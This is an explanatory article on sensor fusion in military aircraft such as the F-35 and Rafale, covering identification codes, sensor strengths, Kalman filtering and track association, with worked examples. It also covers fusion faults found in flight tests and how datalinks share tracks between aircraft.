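# Sensor fusion in military aircraft and its effect on pilots' attack decisions

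## From separate instruments to one picture

In a military aircraft, sensor fusion is the use of software to combine data from several sensors and radio networks into one estimate of which objects are nearby, where they are and what they are. Fighters have carried radar, infrared and radio-listening equipment for decades, but for most of that time each instrument had its own screen and the crew combined the results in their heads. In newer types, such as the American F-35 and the French Rafale, a computer does much of that work and shows the pilot a single display. Pilots use the display to decide whether to attack, and the target is often an aircraft they will never see with their own eyes. Many details of the systems in service are secret, and the companies that build them wrote much of what is public.

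### What a pilot must know before firing

A pilot on patrol detects an aircraft on radar 80 kilometres away. At that distance the aircraft is beyond visual range, so the pilot must rely on sensors to identify it. US forces use code words that distinguish a contact's identity from the crew's permission to fire at it. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a manual from a joint doctrine centre of the US forces, defines a BOGEY as a contact whose identity is unknown. A BANDIT is a confirmed enemy, but the term does not authorise an attack. A HOSTILE is an enemy that the crew is cleared to fire at under the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when and against what a crew may fire.

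To reclassify a contact from BOGEY to HOSTILE, the pilot needs a position and course accurate enough to aim a missile, evidence of whose aircraft it is, and some idea of who else is close to it. A pilot can say DECLARE to ask a controller for a contact's identity. One permitted answer is FURBALL, which means that friendly and non-friendly aircraft are within five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) of each other. The pilot may then know that an enemy is present without knowing which contact it is. The rules can also depend on evidence unrelated to the aircraft's type. OUTLAW, for example, means that a contact has met the rules' criteria for its point of origin.

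ALSSA warns that HOSTILE has a different meaning as a datalink label, so a crew that reads "hostile" on a screen should not take it as permission to shoot.

### What each sensor measures

A radar transmits radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives the distance to an object very accurately. It measures direction less accurately, and Michael Skaff (2013), a Lockheed Martin engineer, rates this ability as only fair. The resulting position error grows with distance. At 80 kilometres, an error of one degree moves the estimated position about 1.4 kilometres to the side. A fighter's radar also looks mainly forward. *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012), from the defence website SLDinfo, puts the F-35 radar's view at about 10,000 square degrees, or about a quarter of a full sphere. An enemy with the right receiver can also detect a radar's transmissions. *F-35 Mission Systems Design,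 Development, and Verification* (2018), by four Lockheed engineers, Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, lists features of the F-35's radar that make its transmissions harder to exploit.

Infrared sensors detect heat and have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They measure direction very precisely but distance poorly or not at all, and they transmit nothing. The F-35 carries two kinds. Six fixed cameras cover the whole sphere around the aircraft, mainly to warn of missile launches, and can track other aircraft at short range in clear air. A separate high-magnification camera under the nose looks along one narrow line of sight and has a laser to measure distance. The Rafale also uses a laser for this. Omnirole Rafale (2018) carries a promotional account in which the pilot can make an intercept with the radar off, using the infrared system for direction and its laser for range. The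 laser does transmit, though only in a narrow beam.

Passive radio receivers detect transmissions from emitters, meaning radars and radios. They can suggest what an object is as well as where it is, because different types of radar transmit in different patterns. The F-35 compares what it receives with a mission data file, a library that specialists prepare from intelligence before the flight. The aircraft's main receiving antennas measure only horizontal direction, according to Lemons and colleagues, so the system has to work out distance by other means, such as combining bearings from several aircraft. Passive receivers cannot detect an enemy who keeps every radar and radio switched off. The system may also detect an emitter but fail to identify it if it is missing from the library.

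IFF (identification friend or foe) is a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because airliners and friendly aircraft with broken or wrongly set transponders cannot give the military reply.

Datalinks are radio networks that pass information between aircraft, ships and ground stations, so pilots can learn of objects that their own aircraft's sensors have not detected. But the same object may then appear twice, in slightly different places, once from the pilot's radar and once from a datalink report.

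These strengths and weaknesses explain much of the appeal of fusion. An infrared sensor can measure a target's direction precisely, and a radar can measure its distance. Together they locate the target more accurately than either could alone.

### Tracks and the tactical picture

The aircraft's software combines separate sensor measurements that seem to come from one object into a track, a running record of the object's estimated position, velocity and identity. According to Lemons and colleagues, each track in the F-35 also includes an estimate of its own accuracy and a level of confidence in the identity. The identity consists of which side the object is on, its class and its type. The tactical picture is the set of tracks that the pilot sees on one display.

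Software calculates each track, and a track can fail to match a real aircraft. The software can create two tracks for one aircraft, or merge two aircraft in close formation into one track. Beyond visual range, the pilot has no separate view of the target to check the track against, so a track error can easily lead to a wrong decision.

### Three cockpit designs

In his 2013 article, Skaff sorts fighter cockpits into three designs. He has a stake in the comparison, since he worked on the F-16's cockpit and was later principal engineer for the F-35's pilot interface. He presents the F-35 as the solution to the faults of older aircraft, but his account of how crews worked in those aircraft is detailed and useful.

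In the oldest design, engineers gave each new sensor its own screen and controls, and the crew fused the information themselves. Skaff reports the experience of a weapon systems officer, who sits behind the pilot in the F-15E Strike Eagle, a two-seat fighter-bomber. He had one display for radar, one for electronic warfare and one for the datalink. He scanned all three, adjusted the sensors, built a mental picture of the surrounding airspace and described it to the pilot. The weapon systems officers in a flight of four aircraft then talked to each other to compare what they saw. Skaff says experienced officers did this extremely well, but that gaining the necessary experience took hundreds of hours.

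A pilot in a single-seat F-16 had to do the same work alone. Scott McLaren, a former F-16 pilot who became a test pilot for Lockheed Martin, told the defence writer Robbin Laird in 2018 that radio calls kept disrupting the pilot's mental picture, and that even the best pilots lost some of it each time. He estimated that an F-16 pilot would spend most of a hypothetical ten-minute engagement building a good picture, and that the F-35 presents one in less than a minute. McLaren was describing his employer's aircraft, and he gave these figures as an illustration, not as results from a timed trial, though it is easy to believe that the F-35 is faster.

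The second design puts every sensor and datalink report on one display. The crew no longer has to look from screen to screen, but the display still shows everything from each source, so one aircraft can appear as several symbols. Skaff calls this track clutter. Some aircraft of this generation also combine matching tracks, but the pilot still has to control the sensors and tell the rest of the flight what is happening.

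Skaff's best-known example comes from his time as a new F-16 pilot, when his unit flew a training fight against fighters that had just received JTIDS, an early datalink terminal. The opponents could see every aircraft, friend or foe, with its speed, altitude and heading relative to them, all drawn on top of the radar display. According to Skaff, they lost because they fixed their attention on the screen and forgot the fight outside the canopy. The joke afterwards was that "they died with more SA than anyone", where SA is situation awareness, a pilot's understanding of what is going on around the aircraft. The story shows that pilots can have information on a screen without being able to use it. It is weaker evidence against the overlaid display itself, because the equipment was new to the opponents and they may have lost for lack of practice.

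In the third design, true fusion, software called a fusion engine merges the sensors' reports about each object into one track before anything reaches the screen. In the F-35 it also directs the sensors and sends its results to other aircraft. If the infrared system has a precise direction but no distance, the fusion engine points the radar along the same line to measure the range. If an object leaves the radar's field of view, the surrounding infrared cameras can maintain the track until another sensor picks the object up. The pilot doesn't have to do any of this. Lemons and colleagues point out that earlier pilots spent minutes of an intercept on radar scan patterns, antenna tilt and gain.

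SLDinfo reports a concern that test pilots would be unable to examine any one sensor, because the automation would bring in the rest of the suite. Engineers therefore added a control that shows only the tracks from a single chosen sensor. This suggests a drawback of fusion that its makers seldom discuss. An officer with three screens could notice that the radar and the datalink disagreed about an aircraft, but a pilot may see only the result after software has resolved the disagreement.

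The third design still had display clutter. Lemons and colleagues write that the last few software versions of the F-35's main development phase were aimed at reducing it, because so much data arrived from other aircraft that it was hard to ensure each track was real and not a duplicate. With fusion, software engineers had to deal with clutter that had previously demanded the crew's attention, and they needed several attempts.

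### How fusion reached the cockpit

Computer help for fighter pilots began as an attempt to advise them as well as give them a clearer picture. From 1986 to 1992 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme called Pilot's Associate. An early paper, *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), describes a network of cooperating expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists) meant to help the pilot manage information and control the aircraft. DARPA also used the project to test speech processing, knowledge-based software and parallel computing. According to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009), the system was meant to analyse the aircraft and its surroundings and make real-time recommendations about the mission and tactics.

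The F-22, which entered service with the US Air Force in 2005, brought fusion into an operational fighter. SLDinfo describes the F-35's version as a refinement of the F-22's, and Northrop Grumman developed the F-35's radar from the F-22's. Lockheed also adopted the F-16 and F-22 programmes' practice of releasing software in blocks, starting with basic functions. The stated aim for the F-35 was to return the pilot to the role of tactician.

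Dassault describes its Rafale in almost the same words, claiming that fusion makes the pilot a "tactical decision maker", whereas earlier pilots were sensor operators. Its web page *Synthesise and facilitate* lists the sources that the Rafale combines: radar, the infrared and optical system in the nose, the electronic warfare suite, IFF, datalinks, and even the heat-seeking heads of the missiles under its wings. According to slides that Dassault Aviation (2017) prepared with the French Navy, each track uses the values from the most precise sensor. Choosing the best value is simpler than computing a weighted combination of all of them, but manufacturers call both "fusion". The makers of the Eurofighter Typhoon and the Gripen E also advertise fusion, and Chinese and Russian sources claim it for the J-20 and the Su-57, but outsiders can check very little about how well any of these systems performs.

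### Four stages at which automation can act

Pilot's Associate and the F-35's fusion engine automate different parts of a pilot's work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a widely used way to describe the difference. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choosing stage, the paper sets out a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the person. Intermediate steps include a computer that suggests one option, one that carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and one that gives the person a limited time to veto.

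In a fighter, software that points the radar at a gap in the data automates information gathering. Merging the measurements into a track and estimating its identity is analysis. Recommending which track to attack first is choice, and releasing the weapon is action. The F-15E officer with three screens did most of the analysis himself. Pilot's Associate extended automation to choice by recommending tactics, while the F-35's fusion engine mostly automates information gathering and analysis.

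Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. Sensor fusion gives an F-35 pilot more time for tactics but less direct contact with the evidence behind each track. The pilot still chooses whether to fire, but bases that choice on a position and an identity that software has already worked out.

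## How measurements become tracks

A fusion engine builds tracks by repeating a short cycle. It predicts where every tracked object should be, compares new measurements with those predictions, and assigns measurements to tracks. It then corrects the tracks that received a measurement, starts new tracks for unmatched measurements, and drops tracks that have gone too long without a measurement.

Engineers often describe this work using the JDL model, which a working group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence body, drew up around 1991. The revised version divides fusion into numbered levels. Level 0 turns a sensor's raw signals into usable data. Level 1 combines those data into estimates of individual objects, which includes tracking. Levels 2 and 3 deal with how the objects relate to each other and what may happen next, and Level 4 adjusts the process itself, for example by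 redirecting a sensor. The F-35's fusion engine works mainly at Levels 1 and 4.

The basic methods are public. NATO's AGARD published *Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Data Fusion, Tracking and Identification Techniques for Guidance and Control* in 1996. In 2023, *Perspectives On Information Fusion*, a magazine from the field's professional society, ISIF, carried an article by five of the JDL model's developers on how the model evolved. Manufacturers publish much less about how they have applied the methods in particular aircraft.

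### Predicting and correcting

A track consists mainly of an estimated position and velocity, written x, and a covariance, written P, which describes how uncertain those estimates are and in which directions. *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001), a set of lecture notes from the University of Sydney, covers fusion as repeated use of Bayes' theorem, in which each new measurement updates the probabilities calculated from earlier ones. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, does this for bell-shaped errors and simple motion, and many trackers use some version of it.

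The filter begins by moving the track forward in time:

x⁻ = Fx

P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

F carries the object along its present course, and Q adds uncertainty because the object may have turned or changed speed. (The raised minus sign marks a prediction.) An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second that begins a level 3 g turn will be about 340 metres from its predicted straight path after five seconds. If the engineers set Q too small, the software will look for the aircraft in the wrong place and may lose it. If they set it too large, the software will accept measurements from a neighbouring aircraft. Lemons and colleagues write that the F-35 can also estimate a manoeuvring aircraft's acceleration, which should improve its predictions during a steady turn.

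When a measurement z arrives, the filter compares it with what the sensor should have measured if the prediction were right:

v = z − Hx⁻

S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹

x = x⁻ + Kv

P = (I − KH)P⁻

H converts a position and velocity into the quantity that the sensor measures, such as a bearing. The residual v is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. R describes the sensor's errors, and S is the total expected error in v, from the prediction and the sensor together. K is a weight that determines how far the track moves toward the measurement. The track moves nearly all the way when the prediction is vague and the sensor is precise, and barely moves in the opposite case. The last line reduces the track's stated uncertainty, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one.

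### An example at 80 kilometres

The figures in this example don't describe any real aircraft. A target is 80 kilometres away. The radar's typical error is 50 metres in range and 0.5 degrees in bearing, or about 700 metres sideways at that distance. The radar therefore places the target in a long, thin region across the line of sight. An infrared sensor has a typical bearing error of 0.05 degrees, or about 70 metres sideways, but gives no range.

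Only the radar measures range, so the fused range error stays at 50 metres. Both sensors measure bearing, and the filter weights each by the inverse of its squared error:

1/σ² = 1/700² + 1/70²

This gives a fused sideways error σ of just under 70 metres, with the infrared measurement receiving 99% of the weight and the radar measurement 1%. The fused estimate is accurate to about 50 metres by 70 metres, and the region where the target probably lies is a tenth of the size it would be with radar alone.

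With these figures, the Rafale's simpler method of using the most precise sensor's value would also give 50 metres by 70 metres, so weighting the measurements gains almost nothing. Weighting helps more when two sensors are about equally precise. Combining two independent bearings, each with an error of 70 metres, reduces the error to about 50 metres.

All of this depends on the software having the right figures for each sensor's errors. In the concept paper *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion*, Lockheed Martin engineers Mitchell and Schuck (2024) quote a maxim from David Hall and Alan Steinberg's 2001 paper *Dirty Secrets in Multisensor Data Fusion*: "sensor performance information is critical for sensor fusion applications."

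Suppose the software in the example uses a radar bearing error of 0.1 degrees when the real error is 0.5. It will give the radar 20% of the weight and report a sideways error of about 62 metres for the track. This looks like an improvement, but the real error will be about 150 metres, more than twice that of the infrared sensor alone.

### Which measurement belongs to which track

The example assumed that both sensors had measured the same aircraft. In a crowded sky, establishing that is often harder than combining the measurements. Data association is the step of deciding whether a new measurement belongs to an existing track or should start a new one.

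The software usually begins by ruling out the impossible pairings with a test that engineers call a gate:

d² = vᵀS⁻¹v

d² is the square of the miss distance, measured in units of the expected error. A miss of 100 metres therefore adds more to d² in a direction where the expected error is small than in one where it is large. For a measurement in two dimensions, 99% of correct pairings should give a d² below 9.21 if the software's error figures are right. The software rejects any pairing with a higher d².

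Suppose that a few seconds later the track's predicted sideways error has grown to 100 metres. A new position measurement arrives with a sideways error of 70 metres and a range that matches the prediction exactly. The combined sideways error is the square root of 100² + 70², or 122 metres. If the measurement is 250 metres to one side of the prediction, d² is (250/122)², or about 4.2, and it passes, but at 450 metres d² is about 13.6 and it fails. The edge of the gate is about 370 metres to either side.

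A measurement that passes the gate may not belong to the track. The gate can be very wide when the sensor is less precise. If the radar alone supplied the new measurement, with its error of 700 metres, the gate would extend more than two kilometres to either side. A friendly aircraft a kilometre from the target could then easily produce a measurement that passes.

When several measurements fall inside several gates, the software has to choose among the pairings. Take two tracks, with B 300 metres to the right of A, and two new measurements that lie 200 and 450 metres to the right of A. With the same combined error as before, the values of d² are:

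| | Measurement 1 (200 m) | Measurement 2 (450 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Track A (0 m) | 2.7 | 13.6, outside the gate |
| Track B (300 m) | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The simplest rule is to match the closest pair first, which would assign Measurement 1 to Track B. Measurement 2 could not then be matched to either track, because B is taken and the measurement lies outside A's gate. The software would treat it as a possible new aircraft, and Track A would receive no measurement. A better rule is to choose the best overall set of pairings. This assigns Measurement 1 to A and Measurement 2 to B, which accounts for both measurements without adding a third aircraft.

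Even the best overall set of pairings can be wrong, so some trackers keep several possible pairings open until later measurements favour one. Mitchell and Schuck write that Level 1 fusion generally has to follow multiple hypotheses because both positions and identities are uncertain. This takes computing power, since ten measurements can pair with ten tracks in more than 3.6 million ways, although gating removes most of them. Lemons and colleagues do not say which method the F-35 uses. With any method, a tactical picture that has one symbol for each object cannot also show the close alternatives that the software rejected.

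### Starting and dropping tracks

A measurement that fits no track may come from a new aircraft, but it may also be noise, or a correct measurement that fell outside its gate. With a 99% gate, one correct measurement in a hundred falls outside. If an aircraft were tracking 35 objects and measured each once a second, it would wrongly reject a measurement about every three seconds. Showing the pilot a new symbol each time would soon fill the display with symbols for aircraft that don't exist.

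Trackers commonly deal with this by treating a new track as tentative until more measurements support it, for example three matches in five attempts. At one measurement per second, confirming a track this way takes at least three seconds. In that time, two fighters approaching head-on at 250 metres per second each get 1.5 kilometres closer.

Dropping a track involves a similar compromise. Sensors lose aircraft for ordinary reasons. For instance, when a target flies across a radar's line of sight, its echo can be hard to separate from the ground's. The software can continue the track on prediction alone, but the uncertainty grows at every step. If it continues the track for too long, the pilot sees an aircraft on the display that may have turned away or landed. If it drops the track too soon and the target reappears, it may start a new track and lose all the information from the old one, including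 whose aircraft it was.

### How the F-35 decides where to look

Besides processing the measurements it receives, the F-35's fusion engine influences which ones it will get next. Lemons and colleagues describe this as a closed loop. One software module models the objects in the air, and another models those on the surface. If an object could be in the air or on the surface, such as something low and slow, both modules receive its data. Each module associates the incoming measurements with tracks and updates the estimates.

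About once a second, the engine ranks the tracks by priority and checks whether each track's position and velocity are accurate enough and its identity complete enough. It adds any shortfall to a list. A scheduler then selects a sensor command that could fix each shortfall, while reserving some sensor time for searching the rest of the sky. The new measurements enter the same loop.

Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion and a co-author of the paper, illustrated why the aircraft needs such a scheduler with the example of an F-35 that has 35 other aircraft nearby, Aviation Today reported from a conference in June 2018. The infrared sensors might detect all 35, but they give only a direction for each and cannot distinguish friend from foe. The electronic warfare system detects 22, and only six are within the radar's field of view.

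In Frey's example, the radar isn't measuring the range of 29 of the 35 aircraft. The report doesn't say how many of the six on radar are also among the 22, so between seven and 13 aircraft are known only as a heat source in some direction. According to the report, the fusion engine can nevertheless show the location of all 35 and indicate which are foes, with a percentage confidence in each determination. It would need more data to do so, which Frey said could come from friendly forces' reports or from several aircraft triangulating the position of a target they observe from different directions. The example is a manufacturer's description of how the system should work, not a test result, and it is optimistic to assume that infrared would detect all 35 at once, given the surrounding cameras' short range.

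The sensors cannot fill every gap at once. The high-magnification camera points in only one direction at a time, so if it needed two seconds per aircraft (an assumed figure), it would take more than a minute to cover all 35. Frey said that the system automatically gives a nearby target high priority, because the pilot will soon have to decide what to do about it, and may give the same target lower priority when it is farther away.

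This rule is sensible, but it means that software determines what the aircraft examines closely. Low-priority tracks get fewer measurements and are less accurate, and the pilot may not know whether that is due to the ranking or the limits of the sensors. The division of time between existing tracks and background search also affects how soon the aircraft finds something new. A distant fighter about to launch a missile could matter more than a nearby transport, but in his brief account Frey doesn't explain how the system weighs distance against other signs of danger. He did say that pilots can ask for particular information or targets, though to use that option well, a pilot has to suspect that something is missing.

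The specialists who prepare mission data files also help shape these choices before take-off. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF*, the Pentagon test office's report for the 2015 fiscal year, explains that the files drive the sensors' search settings and help identify what the sensors detect. The same report criticised the laboratory that produces the files for the US fleet. The programme office had forced the laboratory to cut short its planned testing and deliver a limited set of data to meet the Marine Corps' deadline for declaring the aircraft ready in July 2015.

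### How tracks go wrong

If two aircraft fly close together, the software may merge them into one track. In the earlier example, a second aircraft 300 metres from the first would give a d² of about 6, well inside the gate. If the software alternates between measurements of the two, the track will settle between them, perhaps 150 metres from each. Every measurement makes the track look more certain, although there is no aircraft at its centre. The pilot then counts one opponent instead of two. When the pair separates, the software must assign the old track and its identity to one of them.

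The opposite fault is a split track, in which one aircraft appears as two. Misaligned sensors are a common cause. If an infrared sensor's mounting is out by 0.3 degrees, every bearing it reports will be about 420 metres off at 80 kilometres. With the combined error of 122 metres, d² is nearly 12, so the measurement fails the gate and may start a second track. A misalignment of 0.1 degrees is harder to notice but can still do harm. The offset is 140 metres, so the measurement easily passes the gate and pulls the track to one side. More measurements from the same sensor don't help, because they all contain the same error. Two more of Hall and Steinberg's maxims apply here: there is no substitute for a good sensor, and later processing cannot repair earlier errors.

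Software can also swap two identities when aircraft cross paths, especially at a shallow angle. If two aircraft approach the sensor side by side at 250 metres per second, on headings ten degrees apart, the sideways distance between them changes by only about 44 metres per second. Each therefore stays within 370 metres of the other for around 17 seconds, and during that time measurements of either aircraft can pass both gates. The filter uses their predicted courses to tell them apart, which works if they fly straight. But two aircraft that approach each other and then turn away can produce almost the same measurements as two that cross. Because the identity stays with the track, a wrong choice can leave the "hostile" label on a friendly aircraft, while both tracks show accurate positions and nothing looks wrong.

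An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Some jammers record a radar's pulse and send back a copy after a short delay, so that the radar calculates too great a distance. A delay of ten microseconds adds 1.5 kilometres. Fusion gives some protection, since a false echo in an empty part of the sky has no heat source to match it. Lemons and colleagues claim that the F-35 has this kind of protection because its sensors use different parts of the spectrum and an enemy would have to defeat several of them. The protection is weaker if the jammer is on a real aircraft. The infrared sensor then detects an object in the same direction as the radar does, and the software may combine a true bearing with a false range. A range measurement from a laser, or a bearing from another aircraft, could expose the deception.

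In each of these cases the stated uncertainty can be small while the track is badly wrong. The covariance describes the errors expected if the software has paired the measurements correctly, and doesn't include the chance that it has paired them wrongly. The stated uncertainty can also be too small if the software counts one measurement twice, which is a particular danger when aircraft share data.

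Engineers therefore need to measure more than position error. Mitchell and Schuck use measures from the US military's Single Integrated Air Picture programme, including completeness (whether tracks include all the available information on position and identity), clarity (whether there are spurious tracks or conflicting identities) and continuity (whether a track stays with its object for as long as a sensor can observe it). A fusion engine could report positions accurately and still fail on clarity by splitting a track, and on continuity by losing a target and then giving it a new track.

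### What flight tests found

Some of these faults occurred in tests during the F-35's development. Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* quotes the 2014 annual report of Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing. He found fusion "still deficient", both for the aircraft's own sensors and for data from elsewhere. He also wrote that the infrared cameras around the aircraft continued to produce many false alarms and false target tracks.

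A year later, DOT&E reported that faults in fusion, electronic warfare and weapons use gave pilots ambiguous threat displays. The programme had tried to correct the fusion faults with an experimental software version, which it flew 17 times in March 2015. Performance improved somewhat, but the aircraft still had trouble distinguishing ground targets from clutter. The programme decided to release the earlier version to the fleet and put off the corrections.

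The weapons tests in the same report are probably more revealing. The programme completed 12 test events, and in 11 of them the test control team had to intervene to help the aircraft find, identify and engage the target. The programme also altered the scenarios of four events to work around the system's faults, for example by changing the spacing between targets or restricting their manoeuvres and countermeasures. The report doesn't specify which fault led to which change, but target spacing, manoeuvres and countermeasures are what make association difficult, so a successful shot in an altered scenario is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a crowded fight.

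*F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the findings for 2016. POGO is a watchdog group and a persistent critic of the aircraft, but it relies here on Gilmore's last report. The radar and the high-magnification camera would detect the same target, and the software would show it as two. Some pilots switched sensors off to make the extra target disappear, but they then lost the additional information that fusion is meant to provide. The test office called the situation "unacceptable for combat".

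These reports concern software that Lockheed has since replaced, so they shouldn't be read as a description of the F-35 today. Lockheed's later work on display clutter shows that it took the problem seriously. There is little public evidence about newer versions. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published for fiscal year 2025, doesn't discuss false or split tracks. The office could not assess the combat effectiveness of the latest software for most of the fleet because testing was inadequate. Testers had filed 17 deficiency reports against that software during the year, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

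The 2025 report also describes instability in the mission systems, which can force a pilot to reset them in flight. DOT&E warns that this could have severe consequences in combat. Nobody knows exactly how often resets happen, because the maintenance system doesn't log them automatically and pilots have tended to underreport them.

### Limits of tuning, and some proposed remedies

Mitchell and Schuck offer a plausible explanation for why such faults persisted through years of work, although the mathematics is well understood. Engineers have to tune each fusion engine to particular sensors and kinds of target, which takes deep expertise and a large investment. A fighter's engine may perform superbly on the air-to-air tracks for which it was tuned, but work poorly or fail completely on other data. Mitchell and Schuck propose running several engines side by side, sending each measurement to the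 engines that handle it best, and selecting the best resulting track. They therefore have an interest in stressing the limits of a single engine, and their design is meant more for large command networks than for a single aircraft. But both engineers work for the F-35's manufacturer, and they still describe a fighter's fusion engine as reliable only within bounds.

Another approach is to combine the data earlier. In what Newman and Mitzel call a typical legacy process, each sensor system processes its own data and decides what counts as a detection, and the fusion software receives only those detections. They favour upstream fusion, which works on raw or nearly raw data and can reveal faint targets that separate sensors miss. Suppose that each of two sensors reports a detection only if a signal is at least four times its typical noise, and that a target produces a signal of three times the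 noise in both. Neither sensor reports anything. If the software added the two raw signals, and their noise were independent, the combined signal would be about 4.2 times the noise, enough to cross the threshold. Newman and Mitzel report significant improvements in detection, tracking and classification from ground, maritime and space applications, which differ from air combat. However, raw data take far more capacity to move and process. The F-35's fusion engine receives both measurements and tracks, including emitter tracks that the electronic warfare system has already processed.

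Researchers have also begun to apply machine learning to association. AIAA's *Sensor Systems and Information Fusion* (2022), the proceedings of an American aerospace conference, includes a paper by Jason Wadley and Kent Engebretson on using artificial intelligence for this step. A learned method generally replaces some of the hand-written rules with a neural network, which engineers train on encounters where they know the correct pairings. The network may pick up patterns that a simple distance test misses, such as how aircraft in a formation tend to turn together. It would still depend on its training encounters, much as a conventional fusion engine depends on its tuning, and an enemy has good reason to fly in ways that the training did not include. Lemons and colleagues mention no learned component in the F-35's association step.

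## How aircraft share the picture

Reports from other aircraft, ships and ground stations sometimes help fusion software locate a target that no single aircraft could. But they also cause errors that a lone aircraft would not have. The software has to determine which reports describe the same object, and whether two reports that agree are based on separate evidence.

### What the two datalinks carry

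The Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), one of the F-35's two main datalinks, connects a small group of F-35s. Aviation Today reported that Greg Lemons told the 2018 conference that MADL is best thought of as a way to extend one avionics system across several aircraft, and that engineers designed it around a flight of four. According to Lemons and colleagues, an F-35 sends the others the estimated position and velocity of each air and surface track, their covariance, identification features and passive radio data.

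Sending the covariance can make the combined position much more accurate. In the earlier example, a radar located a target to within 50 metres in range and 700 metres sideways. If a second F-35 sees the same target at a right angle to the first, with the same errors, each aircraft's small error lies in the direction of the other's large one. Together they locate the target to about 50 metres in both directions. If each had sent only a position and a single error figure of 700 metres, the receiving software would have to assume that error in every direction, and the combined error would be about 500 metres.

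The other datalink, Link 16, is older and connects many types of aircraft, ships and ground units. Participants take turns transmitting short messages in a fixed format. The standard message for an air track gives its position, course, speed and identity, and rates its quality with a single number, which can't show in which direction the track is most uncertain. Even so, Link 16 greatly improved fighters' results in US Air Force trials, and it reaches far more units than MADL. Aviation Today reported that the US had dropped a plan to add MADL to the F-22.

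Aircraft can also interpret the same Link 16 message differently. Lemons said that the standard leaves a lot of leeway, so senders may believe they have passed on good information when "all you've given them is something that confuses their software". Lockheed's engineers therefore flew with a Link 16 receiver to see what other aircraft would receive from the F-35.

Secrecy also limits what the F-35 shares. Lemons and colleagues describe software between the fusion engine and the radios that translates the data into each link's format and checks that the data's classification suits the link. A pilot on Link 16 may therefore receive less information than the F-35 has, even where the message format has room for more.

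Each aircraft computes its own picture from its own sensors and the messages it receives. Two pilots in the same flight can therefore see different pictures, for example if one aircraft misses a message or pairs a report with a different track. Lockheed Martin's promotional article *How the F-35 Connects the Battlespace* (2025) claims instead that fusion creates "a single integrated picture of the battlefield".

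### Locating an emitter from two aircraft

A single bearing from a passive antenna places an emitter somewhere along a line but doesn't give its distance. With a second bearing from another aircraft, the software can calculate where the two lines cross.

Take two aircraft flying side by side, 20 kilometres apart. The left one detects a radar about 7 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and the right one detects it about 7 degrees to the left. The lines cross 80 kilometres in front of them. If R is the distance to the emitter, b the spacing between the aircraft and σ the error of each bearing in radians, the typical error in distance is roughly:

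√2 × R²σ / b

With an assumed bearing error of one degree (0.0175 radians), the distance error is about 8 kilometres and the sideways error about one kilometre. That is accurate enough to warn a pilot or point another sensor, but much too imprecise for most attacks. Doubling the spacing to 40 kilometres halves the distance error to about 4 kilometres. Halving the distance to the emitter instead reduces the error to about 2 kilometres, because the error grows with the square of the distance.

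A single aircraft could locate a ground radar by taking bearings from different points along its path. At 250 metres per second, it would need 80 seconds to cover 20 kilometres. An airborne emitter would probably move a long way in that time, so a second aircraft is especially useful for locating fighters.

With two emitters, the software also has to pair the bearings correctly. Suppose a second radar is 10 kilometres to the right of the first, also 80 kilometres ahead. Each aircraft now has two bearings, and the four lines cross in four places. Two crossings are the real radars. The other two, about 53 and 160 kilometres ahead, are empty sky or ground. With passive radio data, the software can compare the signals' frequencies and pulse patterns and pair only the bearings whose signals match. This is harder if both radars are of the same type. A third aircraft's bearings would usually miss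 the false crossings, which would help the software rule them out.

### Why shared tracks appear twice

Lemons and colleagues call the amount and detail of the data arriving over MADL one of the largest challenges in designing the F-35's fusion. One reason is that a delayed report can produce a duplicate track. For example, a report on a fighter might be ten seconds old when the software uses it. The software can project the fighter's position forward along its last known course, but if the fighter began a level 3 g turn just after the report, the prediction will be about 1.3 kilometres off. The gate in the earlier example extended about 370 metres to either side, so the report would not match the receiving aircraft's own track of the fighter, and the software might show two fighters.

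Navigation errors put reported targets in the wrong place, much as a misaligned sensor does. Each aircraft measures a target's position relative to itself, so it has to know its own position and heading to tell others where the target is. If its heading is wrong, every target it reports will be off to one side.

Widening the gate would reduce duplicates, but the software would be more likely to merge two real aircraft into one track. Engineers can lessen this trade-off by improving clocks, navigation and error estimates, but some of it remains.

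To prevent duplicate tracks, Link 16 has a rule that when several units track the same object, only the one with the best track should report it. This works if the units recognise that they are tracking the same object. If the positions they calculate for it differ too much, two units may report it, and every other unit on the network receives two tracks.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A less visible error arises when the software matches the reports correctly but mistakes a copy for new evidence. Suppose aircraft A estimates a target's position with a typical error of 100 metres and sends the estimate to aircraft B. B has not detected the target itself, but adds A's estimate to its own picture and sends it back. If A's software treats the returned estimate as an independent measurement, it will combine the two in the usual way:

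1/σ² = 1/100² + 1/100²

This gives an error of about 71 metres. But A has no new information, so the real error is still 100 metres. If the software counted four copies as separate measurements, it would report an error of 50 metres, or 25 metres with 16 copies.

This false precision can also make the software reject good data. Suppose a track has a stated error of 25 metres but a real error of 100 metres, and a new sensor measures the target's sideways position to within 30 metres. The software calculates that the two positions should typically differ by about 39 metres, and sets the edge of the gate at about 118 metres. The typical difference is actually about 104 metres, so roughly a quarter of correct measurements would fall outside the gate, and the software might start a duplicate track for an aircraft it was already following.

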